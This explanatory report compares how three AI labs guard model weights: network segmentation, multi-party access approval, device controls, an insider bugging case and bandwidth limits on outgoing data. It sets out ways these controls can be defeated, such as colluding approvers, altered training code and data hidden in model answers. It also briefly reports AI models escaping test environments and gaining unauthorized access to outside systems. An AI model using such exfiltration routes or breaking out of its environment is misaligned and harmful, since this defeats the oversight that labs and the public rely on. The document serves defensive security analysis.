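To keep attackers from rewriting its security rules, OpenAI defined its infrastructure in code and required several people to approve a change before it took effect. An automated system enforced the expected configuration with every change, usually several times a day, which should also have reversed changes made by hand. OpenAI restricted who could start or read these automated processes because they had access to secrets.

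The layers were not fully independent. Entra ID handled logins and Azure authorized access to the storage, so an attacker who gained control of OpenAI's Azure administration might have got past several layers at once. The exceptions that OpenAI called vital for research create a similar problem. If OpenAI exempts a program from gVisor, the network rules still protect the weights, but much less protection is left if it exempts the same program from those rules too. OpenAI wrote that it made up for exceptions with "appropriate compensating controls", but did not describe any.

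### OpenAI's later statements

OpenAI has published less about its architecture since 2024. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), it wrote that for Stargate, its project to build new data centers, it works with its partners to adopt "zero-trust architectures and hardware-backed security solutions". In a zero-trust network, a device gets no special rights from being inside the network and has to prove its identity to each service it uses. OpenAI did not say which parts of Stargate already worked this way, or whether it would carry over the 2024 design.

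OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework says that OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights both in storage and when they move between machines, which the 2024 post did not mention. It also covers inspections of the buildings that house the machines and limits on how often staff can query an unreleased model. OpenAI runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic "by default", which again leaves room for exceptions.

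The framework does not describe the networks, name a cloud provider or explain how the storage connects to the research machines. The 2024 post is therefore still the best public description of OpenAI's layout, but it describes the layout as it was then. In August 2026, after the breach of its research environment, OpenAI announced that it had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and now required stronger sandboxes for untrusted code. Outsiders cannot tell which of the 2024 layers remain unchanged.

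### Anthropic's segments and build controls

Anthropic's May 2025 report describes its networks and storage in a few sentences. Anthropic uses segmentation, which divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them. This makes it harder for an intruder to move from the first machine they break into, often an employee's laptop, to more sensitive ones. Anthropic also encrypts data, restricts where people may store it, and has security staff review changes to its infrastructure.

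The storage restriction matters because researchers can easily make extra copies of weights while they work. It could match RAND's SL3 rule on central storage, but Anthropic did not say how many locations it allows or whether the restriction covers every checkpoint. Anthropic also did not say how many segments its network has, or which teams' machines share a segment with the weights.

Anthropic was more specific about the software that runs near the weights. Segmentation does little against an attacker who can insert code into a program that already has permission to read the weights. Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change to the code repositories "containing model weights and security infrastructure", so that it can trace the change to the holder of a particular key. It also requires additional reviews for some changes and makes particular teams responsible for critical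 parts of the code.

To avoid slowing its engineers down, Anthropic also uses Claude to help with routine reviews, especially of less sensitive files and small updates to changes that people have already approved. These reviews are important because a signed change can still be harmful, and someone who takes over an engineer's computer may be able to sign changes with the engineer's key.

Attackers can also tamper with a program after the review, in the build pipeline, which turns source code into runnable software. Anthropic verifies signatures in its pipeline using SLSA, an open specification for proving where a program came from and how it was built. According to Google Cloud, SLSA's main ideas came from a system Google had developed for its own infrastructure. Anthropic wrote in *Frontier Model Security* in July 2023 that it was implementing SLSA, and by May 2025 it listed the pipeline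 among the measures it had implemented. The companies have published both a plan and a later result for few of their other controls.

Anthropic's more recent statements, including the training delay that Amodei announced in November 2026, say more about its aims than its layout.

### Google's company-wide infrastructure

Google writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that it protects its models with its Secure AI Framework and its "common security infrastructure". The Secure AI Framework reveals little about where weights are kept. Curry and Chuvakin (2025), in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, described the original framework as a "technology-agnostic, conceptual guide". They wrote a more practical guide, but for Google's cloud customers, not as an account of Google's own research machines.

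The framework also links to a Google Cloud overview of Google's infrastructure, which describes a different approach to separation. Each service has its own cryptographic identity, and its owner can list the other services and engineers allowed to communicate with it. Google does not rely mainly on firewalls or on dividing up its internal network to protect its services, and a program gets no access just because it is on that network. Google Cloud calls this approach BeyondProd and says it bases trust on where code came from, the identity of the service and trusted hardware.

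Because Google does not trust its internal network, an intruder who reaches one machine there should gain less than at a company that does. But an intruder who steals the identity of a service that can read weights may not have to cross any network boundary. Google still keeps its infrastructure in a private range of network addresses and exposes only some machines directly to internet traffic.

Several parts of the Google Cloud overview plausibly apply to weights. Google puts security chips it designed in its servers, and a machine must be running the intended software before it can get credentials for the production network. This should protect a model on those machines as much as any other program. The storage systems encrypt users' data by default before writing it to disk. Weights are not users' data, but Google's applications use the same systems to access physical disks, so weights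 are probably encrypted too.

Google encrypts traffic between the workloads on its cloud infrastructure, but exempts some high-performance workloads if the traffic stays within a data center's physical defenses. Training a large model is an obvious candidate for the exemption because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but Google does not say whether it exempts training.

The most relevant part of Google's design may be how it assigns programs to machines. Google runs programs through Borg, its counterpart to Kubernetes, and usually relies on the operating system to separate programs on the same machine, which is weaker isolation than giving each program its own virtual machine. To limit the damage if one program breaks out, Google Cloud sorts programs into four classes, or "rings", and runs each class on a separate group of machines.

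| Ring | What it contains | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Systems critical to Google's security, such as those that manage identities | Dedicated foundational machines |
| Sensitive | Programs that could cause widespread outages or that can read sensitive data, such as users' data | Production machines |
| Hardened | Less critical programs that use reviewed code or run in a sandbox | Production or development machines |
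| Unhardened | Everything else, including untrusted code | Development machines |

Google does not say which ring contains its model weights. A model that answers users' questions handles their data, so it fits the sensitive ring. Research is harder to place. Google requires reviewed code for most production work, but writes that this requirement can slow early development and that some programs must always run without it, such as experiments "with no sensitive data".

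Research programs that load unreleased weights should not run among unhardened programs if Google counts those weights as sensitive. Otherwise, they could share development machines with untrusted code, and Google acknowledges that one program on those machines might compromise another. Even the sensitive ring may fall short of RAND's SL3 benchmark, which bars machines that hold weights from running anything less secure, because Google fills spare capacity on production machines with hardened programs. Google considers these a small risk to other programs on the same machines, and it follows RAND's goals rather than its benchmarks.

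In its framework, Google mentions isolating weights only as a possible measure at Level 4, the highest level it recommends. Google may already isolate some weights or protect them in other ways it hasn't described, but its public documents support only the conclusion that weights get the general protection of its infrastructure.

### One checkpoint from training to users

A single checkpoint passes through several of these systems. During training, the weights are in the memory of many chips at once. In 2024, OpenAI trained its models in its Azure research environments. Anthropic referred to "secure computing environments" that hold weights, and listed cloud-hosted systems among the likely targets of an attack. Its May 2025 report did not say whether its training machines have their own network segment. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* says Google trained the model on its own TPU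 chips but does not describe the network around them.

OpenAI described its storage most clearly, reporting private links and, by 2026, encryption. Anthropic reported encryption and restricted locations. Readers have to infer Google's protections from rules written for other data. Every copy of a checkpoint is another target, but none of the three companies says in these documents how many copies it keeps or when it deletes old ones.

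Anthropic says it has procedures for destroying storage media securely. Google Cloud says it wipes its encrypted drives before they leave the company, with two independent checks, and shreds any that fail. These procedures should keep a thief from recovering weights from a discarded disk, but they don't cover a forgotten copy on a running server.

Researchers then load the checkpoint to evaluate it. This can be riskier than storing it, because some tests let the model write and run code. A flaw in the test software could let that code reach other machines, as happened in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. OpenAI had reported two months earlier that it ran models in sandboxes. Google checks models for dangerous abilities during development, but its framework does not specify which machines it uses for these checks.

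Anthropic gives a clearer answer on its transparency page, updated in July 2026. It runs internal evaluations on its own infrastructure, and outside evaluators use the model through an API, which lets their programs send questions and receive answers. An evaluator with only API access never has the checkpoint, so a break-in at the evaluator's office would not expose the file. Anthropic does not say whether its evaluation machines are separate from its training machines.

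To release a model, a company has to copy the weights to the machines that serve customers, often in several data centers. The companies have published little about this transfer. OpenAI encrypts weights in transit, and Google automatically encrypts its services' traffic between data centers. Anthropic requires outside partners that handle its models to have controls equivalent to its own. These include logical separation, which uses software to keep systems apart, and an approval step before a model goes into service.

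OpenAI's 2024 post covers only research machines. The section on weights in its 2026 framework covers "unreleased" weights, which leaves out most of the models customers use. Although released models are less secret, their weights are still private.

Google has described one serving system, Private AI Compute, in more detail. It processes users' personal data with large models on Google's servers. Its TPU machines run only software that has passed attestation, a check in which the hardware proves which program it is running. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed the system for Google, noted that it is "centralized on Borg Prime", so at least one of Google's model-serving systems depends on Borg.

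Google designed Private AI Compute to protect users' data, not weights. Copying weights from a machine that rejects unapproved software would also be harder, but Google has not said that it serves all its models on such machines. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* tells customers who train their own models that they must secure the weights themselves. For managed models such as Gemini, it says that the provider is responsible, which in Gemini's case is Google.

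### Connected segments and air gaps

None of these arrangements is an air gap. OpenAI's researchers connected to their environments through a VPN, and programs inside could send data to approved internet addresses. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which implies that some data can leave. Google's production machines are part of a global network that serves billions of people.

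Press reports in July 2025 made OpenAI's separation sound stricter. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that the company had air-gapped "portions" of its infrastructure to physically isolate critical data from outside networks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which drew on the same Financial Times story, described a rule weaker than an air gap, under which internal systems stay offline unless they get explicit approval for internet access.

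The Decoder's version is closer to what OpenAI published in 2024, when it already blocked connections it had not approved. The two versions could describe different systems, and OpenAI may have air-gapped some machines without saying so. The research environment involved in the July 2026 breach was not air-gapped, because the models inside it reached Hugging Face over the internet.

Air gaps are most practical for weights that few people need to use. A company could keep old checkpoints offline, or study an unreleased model in a closed room, but it cannot serve customers online from a network that has no internet connection. In 2025, Anthropic treated air gaps as something it might eventually need, and by October 2026 it had not announced one around its weights.

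## Who can get access to the weights

Network rules control which machines can reach the weights, but a company also has to decide which employees may open the files, for how long, and who else must approve. OpenAI described its procedure in June 2024 and Anthropic in May 2025. Google DeepMind published a range of possible restrictions in May 2024 but has not said which it uses.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic try to avoid standing access, which is permission that lasts until someone removes it. If 40 engineers each need the weights for four hours a week and have standing access, a thief could use any of the 40 accounts at any time. If each permission ends after four hours, on average only about one account can open the files at a given moment (40 × 4 hours, out of the 168 hours in a week). A thief who has taken over an engineer's laptop can still wait for the engineer to get access.

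### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI built its own service, AccessManager, to handle requests for access to internal systems. As OpenAI described it in 2024, an employee who wanted to open stored weights would go through these steps:

1. The employee searches AccessManager for the resource, such as a storage account that holds weights.
2. An OpenAI model suggests roles, or sets of permissions, that would give access to it.
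3. The employee requests a role, and AccessManager passes the request to the approvers that OpenAI's policy names for that resource.
4. If the storage holds weights from the research environment, more than one person has to approve.
5. The permission expires after a set period unless the employee renews it.

The model, GPT-4 at the time, addresses a common problem in large companies. Employees often can't find the narrow role that fits their task, so they ask for a broad one they know will work. An engineer who needs to read one checkpoint might end up with permission to read and delete everything in the same storage system. Anyone who takes over the engineer's account then gets the same permissions. OpenAI relied on the employee who chose the role and the approvers who examined the request to catch bad suggestions. It did not publish figures on whether employees' permissions had become narrower.

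OpenAI could make the rules for each resource "stringent or flexible". This lets researchers get ordinary tools quickly, but the protection depends on OpenAI labeling each resource correctly. If a researcher copied a checkpoint into storage that OpenAI had not marked as sensitive, the looser rules for that storage would presumably apply.

OpenAI left out several details that affect how strong the procedure is. It did not say how many people had to approve a request, whether the requester counted as one of them, how long permission lasted, or what renewal involved. If an employee can renew access with one click, the expiry date mainly removes permissions that people have stopped using, whereas requiring the same approvals as the original request would make a second person regularly reconsider whether the employee still needs the weights.

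### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic proposed its own two-person rule in *Frontier Model Security* in July 2023, comparing it to a vault that needs two people with two keys. Nobody would have permanent access to the most important systems. An employee would have to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic noted that manufacturers and financial companies already had similar rules, and that large technology companies used them against both insiders and the most advanced outside attackers. It thought that even young AI companies could adopt such a rule, and wrote that it was implementing the controls itself.

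By May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had automated the procedure for "any employee needing access to model weights". The employee has to prove their identity with a physical security key, a small device that performs a cryptographic check at login, so a thief who has only tricked them into revealing a password can't get through. The employee then has to give a reason for the request, and a second person has to authorize it at the time. Access ends automatically after a limited period.

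A coworker who reviews each request as it arrives can compare it with what the employee is working on that day and call to check that the employee really sent it. If a manager instead approves a year of access in January, the manager can't make these checks when someone uses that access in June.

Anthropic also expected the system to help its security staff detect theft. If few people have access at any moment, there is less activity to watch, and the staff can compare what each person does with the reason that person gave for needing access. An engineer who asked for access to fix a failed test and then started copying the whole model would stand out.

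The 2023 proposal would have applied two-party control to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a leading model. In 2025, Anthropic reported this control only for employees who needed the weights, and it had separate review rules for code changes. Anthropic may have applied two-party control more widely, but the public documents don't show that it did.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar procedures, but only Anthropic mentions the stated reason and the physical key, and only OpenAI explains how it tries to keep permissions narrow. More surprisingly, Anthropic uses two-party control, which is mainly useful against people who can ask for the weights, although its ASL-3 standard excludes those insiders. When it announced the new protections, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defenses against "more sophisticated insider threats", so it apparently thought the control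 gave some protection against them but not enough to promise that it would stop them.

### Programs on staff laptops

Approval rules work only if the person using an employee's account is that employee. Anthropic listed attacks on employees' devices first among the six routes it considered. These attacks include infected files, stolen passwords and theft of the device itself. Malware on an engineer's laptop can wait until the engineer logs in with the physical key, then act through the open session.

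To make this harder, Anthropic uses binary allowlisting on its devices. A binary is a program in the form that a computer runs directly, and the allowlist blocks every one that the company has not approved. Traditional antivirus software blocks only programs it recognizes as harmful, so it may miss a newly written one. Anthropic also runs software that watches for suspicious behavior on the devices. It checks the condition of its laptops, manages their settings and buys hardware only from vendors it has vetted.

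Anthropic claimed only that the allowlist and the monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware". A skilled attacker can misuse programs on the list, such as a web browser or the tools engineers use to run scripts. Many employees at an AI company also write and run new programs all day. The company has to either let them run their code on their laptops, which gives an attacker a way around the list, or make them run it elsewhere. Anthropic did not explain how it handles this.

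OpenAI's 2024 post has no comparable description of staff laptops. It mentions checks for unusual logins. These might reveal that someone is using an employee's account from an unfamiliar location, but they help less when the attacker is working through the employee's own machine.

### Google DeepMind's 2024 levels

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* set out five levels of protection, which differed mainly in who could access a model's weights and under what conditions.

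| Level in May 2024 | Who can open the weights | Examples of measures | Google's comparison with RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | No special limit for weights | Ordinary company security, such as extra login checks, basic access rules and simulated attacks | None |
| 1: Controlled access | A limited group, for the most valuable models | Locked-down storage for models and checkpoints; separation of development models from those in service; records of each model's origin that nobody can forge | About level 3 |
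| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Outside the core research team, nobody acting alone, except where the business needs it | Changes to the machine learning software and tools to enforce this rule | About level 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers who can still act alone, but only from special workstations | Hardened workstations that resist tampering and keep more detailed logs | About level 4 |
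| 4: Advanced protection | Generally nobody, even with a colleague's approval | As little trusted software as possible; chips with confidential computing; separate hardware for training and serving valuable models | About level 5 |

Google's Level 2 made a large exception for the core research team, which could still open the weights without asking anyone, although its members probably know best how to use a stolen model. Level 3 kept this exception but protected those developers' accounts and machines from attackers, and added logs that might reveal a dishonest developer afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 rule is stricter on this point because it requires a second person to approve any employee's access, though Anthropic also had exceptions to its controls.

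At Level 4, Google would largely replace human access to the weights with software access. Researchers could still start a training run or send questions to the model, but the programs that load the weights would not let anyone read or copy the files. An attacker who took over two employees' accounts would gain little, because no approval would release the weights. The attacker would have to find a flaw in the software or hardware, which is why Google wanted to keep the amount of trusted software small.

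Google presented the five levels as measures that "may be applied", so the table doesn't show what it was doing in 2024. The company hoped to implement the framework by early 2025. On publishing the second version in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had implemented the framework in its "safety and governance processes for evaluating frontier models such as Gemini 2.0". This statement is about how the company tests and oversees its models, and does not confirm that developers use hardened workstations or that anyone needs a second person's approval to open the weights.

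In the second version, Google also replaced the five-level table with a recommended security level for each dangerous ability. It kept this approach in later versions.

Google's security level numbers have changed meaning since 2024. That year, Google estimated that its own Level 2 was roughly equal to levels 3 to 4 in a 2023 RAND working paper. Its current levels use RAND's numbering, so a model at "Level 2+" today may have weaker protection than Google described for Level 2 in 2024, even though the number looks higher.

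### What a second approval prevents

Multi-party approval works best against a thief who has taken over one employee's account. The thief has to send a request to someone who knows the employee and may question why they need the weights at an unusual hour. A refused request also gives security staff a reason to examine the account. A dishonest employee acting alone has to deceive a colleague too, and the false reason they give becomes evidence if the company later investigates.

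How much protection a second person's approval adds depends on who can approve. Suppose 100 people can request access, and each account has an independent 1% chance of being compromised by an attacker in a given year. The chance that the attacker gets at least one account is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If any of the 100 can approve another's request, the attacker needs two accounts, and the chance of getting at least two is about 26%. If only five of the 100 can approve, the attacker needs one of those five accounts and any other, and the chance falls to about 3%.

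These figures are invented, and real attacks aren't independent, because an attacker who can read one engineer's messages can write a much more convincing message to the next. But the comparison shows that requiring two people is a weak rule if any two employees can approve a request. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many employees can approve requests for weights, or whether their accounts have stronger protection.

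A small group of approvers may have too many requests to review each one carefully. If the 100 people in this example each make two requests a week, each of the five approvers has to consider 40. Most requests will be legitimate, and refusing one may delay a colleague's work. The approvers may start to accept any request that looks normal, and an attacker who has studied earlier requests can write one that does.

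Companies can reduce this problem by limiting the number of requests, which gives approvers more time to examine each one. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard calls for "weight access minimization", and many employees can do their work by sending questions to a model without opening its files. Neither company has published how many requests it receives or refuses, though those numbers would be some of the best evidence of whether approval is a real check.

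### How someone could get around it

Two employees who cooperate can defeat a rule that requires two people. RAND's third class of attack includes insiders, and a well-funded organization might recruit more than one. Requiring a third approver would make this harder but slow down every legitimate request.

An employee whose job requires the weights may not need an accomplice to steal them. They can make an honest request, receive proper approval, and then copy the files. The approver decides whether a person should have access but usually can't see what the person does with it afterwards. The company then depends on monitoring and on limits on the data that can leave.

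People can also get to the weights without requesting access, by altering a program that has permission to read them. The software that trains a model or answers customers' questions has to read the weights constantly, and it would be impractical for a person to approve each reading. Someone might add a few lines to a training program that save an extra copy of a checkpoint somewhere less secure. The company then relies on code reviewers to catch the change, rather than the people who approve access to storage.

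Both companies have review rules for infrastructure or security code, but research code is harder to control because people change it many times a day to try out ideas. Neither company has described a rule that a second person must read the code for every experiment before it runs on machines that hold weights. Such a rule would take a lot of staff time, and a reviewer could still miss a harmful change in a long, unfamiliar program.

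The people who run the approval system might be able to weaken it by adding a friend to the list of approvers, shortening the list to one person, or marking a storage account as less sensitive. OpenAI's storage uses Azure's permissions, so an administrator with enough power in Azure might also be able to grant access there without using AccessManager. OpenAI could guard against this by requiring several people to approve any change to the access rules. Its review rule for infrastructure code may cover some of these changes, but OpenAI did not say whether the rule covers AccessManager's policies or administrators.

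In 2025, Anthropic wanted to improve the metrics it used to check that staff resolved exceptions on time, which suggests that some exceptions were meant to be temporary. A temporary exception that nobody closes becomes standing access, which the approval system is supposed to remove.

### The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026

A criminal case at OpenAI shows an insider risk that these controls do not address. On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's technical progress. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television and concealed in toilet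 paper. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

The engineer was not authorized to enter the room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded him near the room about six times in September. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one after finding the device. Prosecutors say that the new camera showed him entering and looking behind the television, and that he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars.

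OpenAI fired the engineer. In a statement that ABC News published, it said it had so far seen no sign that he had improperly opened or copied weights, source code or customers' data. He had joined in July 2025 and worked on the product team, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that drew on The Wall Street Journal. On 6 November he pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

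Prosecutors have pointed to his contacts with Saudi officials but have not charged him with espionage. In granting him bail of $1 million on 24 November, a judge said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody. They were due to argue the request on 3 December, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

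The case concerns what people say in a room, which AccessManager does not control, and is not evidence that anyone stole weights. A recording could still help someone who later tried to get the weights, for instance by revealing which model was most valuable or which employees worked on it. The physical attacks Anthropic considered in 2025 included hidden surveillance devices and attempts to coerce employees.

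OpenAI's statement also depends on the quality of its records. A system like AccessManager should let OpenAI check whether an employee requested access to weights and who approved it, and the company listed this kind of checking among its goals in 2024. The records would be less useful if someone had used a colleague's account or had hidden code in an approved program. OpenAI has not said whether the engineer ever had permission to open weights, so the public cannot tell whether its access controls stopped him or he never tried to get past them.

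## Limits on the data that can leave

Someone with access to the weights, authorized or not, still has to move the files to a machine the company doesn't control. Egress controls make this harder by limiting the data that can leave a network. OpenAI described a limit on where data can go in 2024, and Anthropic described a limit on how much can leave in a given time in 2025.

### Permitted destinations

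In 2024, OpenAI blocked all outgoing connections from its research environment by default, except those to specific internet destinations. If a program with permission to read a checkpoint tried to send it to any other internet server, the network would block the connection. This rule works without identifying the file or the attacker. It can also stop malicious software from getting instructions from its operator's server.

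Each destination on the allowlist is a possible way out for the weights, so a short list is safer. Research programs need some outside services, for instance to download software packages. OpenAI kept its list short by using private links where services offered them. The company hasn't published the list or its length.

An allowlist is weakest when a permitted service accepts data from anyone. If a company permits connections to a cloud storage service where it keeps datasets, a thief can open an account with the same service and copy the weights into it. A rule that checks only the service's address will let the copy through. A stricter rule could name the accounts that may receive data, but the company would then have to inspect the traffic more closely. A flaw in a permitted service can also open a wider route, and this kind of weakness played a part in the July 2026 breach of OpenAI's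 research environment.

An allowlist also doesn't limit how fast data can leave. Thieves who find a permitted route can use all of its capacity, and OpenAI's 2024 post does not mention a limit on volume.

Google has committed to less. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Level 3 security may include preventing data from leaving, but the framework gives no list of destinations or maximum rate.

### Volume as a defense

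Most secrets that security teams protect, such as emails and source code, take up little space. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that model weights are extremely large, which might make them much easier to secure. A company can limit uploads enough to make sending out a whole model very slow while still allowing ordinary work.

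By May 2025, Anthropic had put what it called "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computing environments that hold its weights. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments. If the security systems detect unusual bandwidth use that could be a theft, they can also block the traffic. Anthropic called this measure "more unique, experimental", but described most of its other new measures as established practice at security-conscious organizations.

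Anthropic expected to lower its rate limits "over time" until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's other security. The limits in May 2025 were therefore presumably not yet that low.

With a volume limit, a company doesn't have to predict the attacker's method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. An allowlist doesn't cap the loss in this way, because a thief who finds one usable destination can send everything. But a volume limit guarantees the cap only if the company has measured all the data that leaves.

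### The transfer-time formula

Network speeds are usually in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, and a byte is eight bits. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the thief can send *r* bits per second, the transfer takes

*t* = 8*S* / *r* seconds.

One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it at 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second takes 800 seconds. The table gives times for one and three terabytes because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". The sizes and speeds are illustrative, because neither company has published its own.

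| Outgoing rate | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send 3 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 278 days |

At the fastest of these rates, the transfer might end before anyone has read the first alert. At 100 megabits per second, a security team that cuts the connection after two hours has lost 90 gigabytes, or 9% of a one-terabyte file. At one megabit per second, the team has about three months to act before the whole file is gone. Part of a file is usually not a working model, although the thief may come back for the rest.

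Thieves can shorten these times by compressing the weights first. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimated that a thief could make the weights up to 16 times smaller with little loss of quality. The transfer time would fall by the same factor, from 93 days to about six.

A company that wants a theft to take at least *T* seconds can rearrange the formula to get a limit of 8*S* / (*cT*). For one terabyte, 90 days and a factor of 16, the limit is about 64,000 bits per second, which would let the whole segment send about 700 megabytes a day. That could be enough for text reports and measurements from a storage system, but a few large datasets or a long video would use it up.

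### Storage systems and customer traffic

A storage segment mainly supplies weights to machines inside the company and rarely needs to send data out. The company can therefore set a very low limit on the segment's traffic to the internet without disrupting much work.

The machines that answer customers' questions have to send data out all day. If a service produces a million tokens a second, and each token takes four bytes as text, it sends four megabytes (32 megabits) of ordinary answers every second, or a terabyte in about 2.9 days. Any limit on the service's outgoing data rate has to be at least that high.

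A thief who tried to take a one-terabyte model in 2.9 days would be noticed, because using the full capacity would displace every answer and customers would complain within minutes. A patient thief would use only the spare capacity. If the company sets the limit 25% above normal traffic to allow for busy periods, a megabyte per second is often free, and one terabyte could leave in about 12 days.

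A thief could also hide data inside the model's answers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagined a 0.64-terabyte model leaking 128 bytes in each user session. The full leak would take 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, or five and a half months at a billion sessions a month. The reply conceded that upload limits make sense only if a lab's total outgoing data is roughly the same scale as the weights of its most capable model, but argued that this was reasonably likely in normal commercial use.

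That assumption is harder to defend for a very popular service. The text sent to a billion users can be far larger than one model's files, and images and audio take up more space than text. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), the type of output and the number of accounts a thief controls can greatly affect the risk.

Researchers have suggested ways to make a tight limit practical for a service with many customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing a model's answers before they cross the limited connection and expanding them on the other side. This helps because ordinary language compresses very well, while weights generally compress less. If compression reduced the text to a fifth of its size, the example service would need 0.8 megabytes a second instead of four, and sending a terabyte at that rate would take about 14 days.

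The paper also outlines a stricter arrangement, in which the strongest model never writes to customers. A weaker "gateway" model writes the full reply and sends the stronger one questions that can be answered in a few bits. The company could then set a very low data limit on the stronger model's connection. This would protect the stronger model's weights without slowing text to customers, although the quality of the replies would depend on how much such short answers could help the weaker model.

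Another approach is to check whether the model produced the outgoing tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates the likelihood that each token was generated by the model as claimed. If an intruder who controls the serving software replaces some tokens with stolen data, the output will deviate from the model's expected behavior. The method uses these deviations to calculate an upper bound on how much information could leave in normal traffic. It doesn't help if a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior.

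In a research project completed by October 2026, Anthropic built a related prototype that checks whether the outputs of its working systems come from a specific set of weights. It also began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one harmless fault. According to its *Previous goals* page, an archive of the roadmap, the purpose was to prevent intruders from secretly altering a model. A similar check might also expose crude attempts to replace answers with stolen data, but Anthropic has not reported using it that way.

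### Conditions for a working limit

A limit has to cover the total sent from all machines, because a thief can split the file among them. If 10,000 servers each send a different 100 megabytes, together they send a terabyte. If each server were limited to 100 megabits per second, they could finish in eight seconds. No single server would have sent an unusual amount, so the company would need to add up the traffic to notice.

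The company also has to account for routes that don't pass through its own network, most importantly cloud storage. A thief with a stolen access token might download weights straight from the cloud provider, or copy them to another customer's storage in the same cloud, without using the connection that the company has limited.

Anthropic's February 2026 report lists two controls separately from its bandwidth limit, but the limit would be easy to avoid without them. One rejects operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations, so a stolen token should be useless on the thief's own machine. The other prevents people and programs from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.

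Companies can also lose track of network routes in test environments. After OpenAI disclosed its July 2026 breach, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from inside a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. In these cases, models attacked outside systems, but the same kind of unexpected connection out of a segment that holds weights would weaken a limit on the data that can leave it.

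Detection works best when normal traffic is low and steady. If a segment normally sends 100 megabits per second and varies by 10%, a thief who sends 5 megabits per second stays within the usual range and can take a terabyte in 18.5 days. An alarm for sudden peaks will miss this. To detect it, the company needs to compare total traffic over days or weeks with what the segment's work should have produced, which is easier if staff know the purpose of every large transfer.

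Some legitimate transfers involve as much data as a theft of the weights would, such as copying a new model to the data centers that will serve it. At one megabit per second, copying a three-terabyte model once would take nine months, so the company has to make an exception to the limit. It can reduce the danger by combining the two kinds of control, allowing high speeds only between particular machines at particular times and keeping the limit low everywhere else.

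A single exception can defeat a bandwidth limit. If one machine that can read the weights has an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief who finds it can copy a terabyte in about 13 minutes, however strict the limits on the other machines are. Anthropic did not say whether any of the exceptions it still had in May 2025 affected its bandwidth limits.

An intruder who takes over network administration may be able to raise a limit set in software, but a physically slow connection has no such setting to change. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore requires companies to enforce the limit in hardware. Anthropic describes its own limits as "network-level restrictions", which could mean either software or hardware.

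### Anthropic's later reports

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic listed bandwidth controls first among ten notable measures for protecting weights, and no longer called them preliminary. It wrote that they make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". That is more modest than its 2025 goal of making it very difficult to steal weights before being detected, so the report is evidence that Anthropic had kept the controls, but not that it had reached the goal. Anthropic did not say what data rate the controls allow or how much they cover, and did not estimate how quickly its staff would notice a theft.

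Anthropic still listed the controls in its next report, in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, notes that the company redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying which six. In the February list, Anthropic had marked a redaction on only one measure, the requirement for a second person's approval. The public therefore can't tell whether Anthropic withheld a known weakness in the bandwidth limits.

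In the same post, Anthropic says it expects its exposure to attack to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. This could make the limits harder to maintain, because each new site needs its own connections, and the company has to find and limit all of them before it moves weights there.

The list of updates to Anthropic's roadmap, which runs to October 2026, does not report progress on bandwidth limits.

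### From a low limit to an air gap

The transfer time grows without bound as the permitted rate approaches zero. An air gap sets the rate to zero, and Anthropic saw its bandwidth controls as preparation for a possible air gap.

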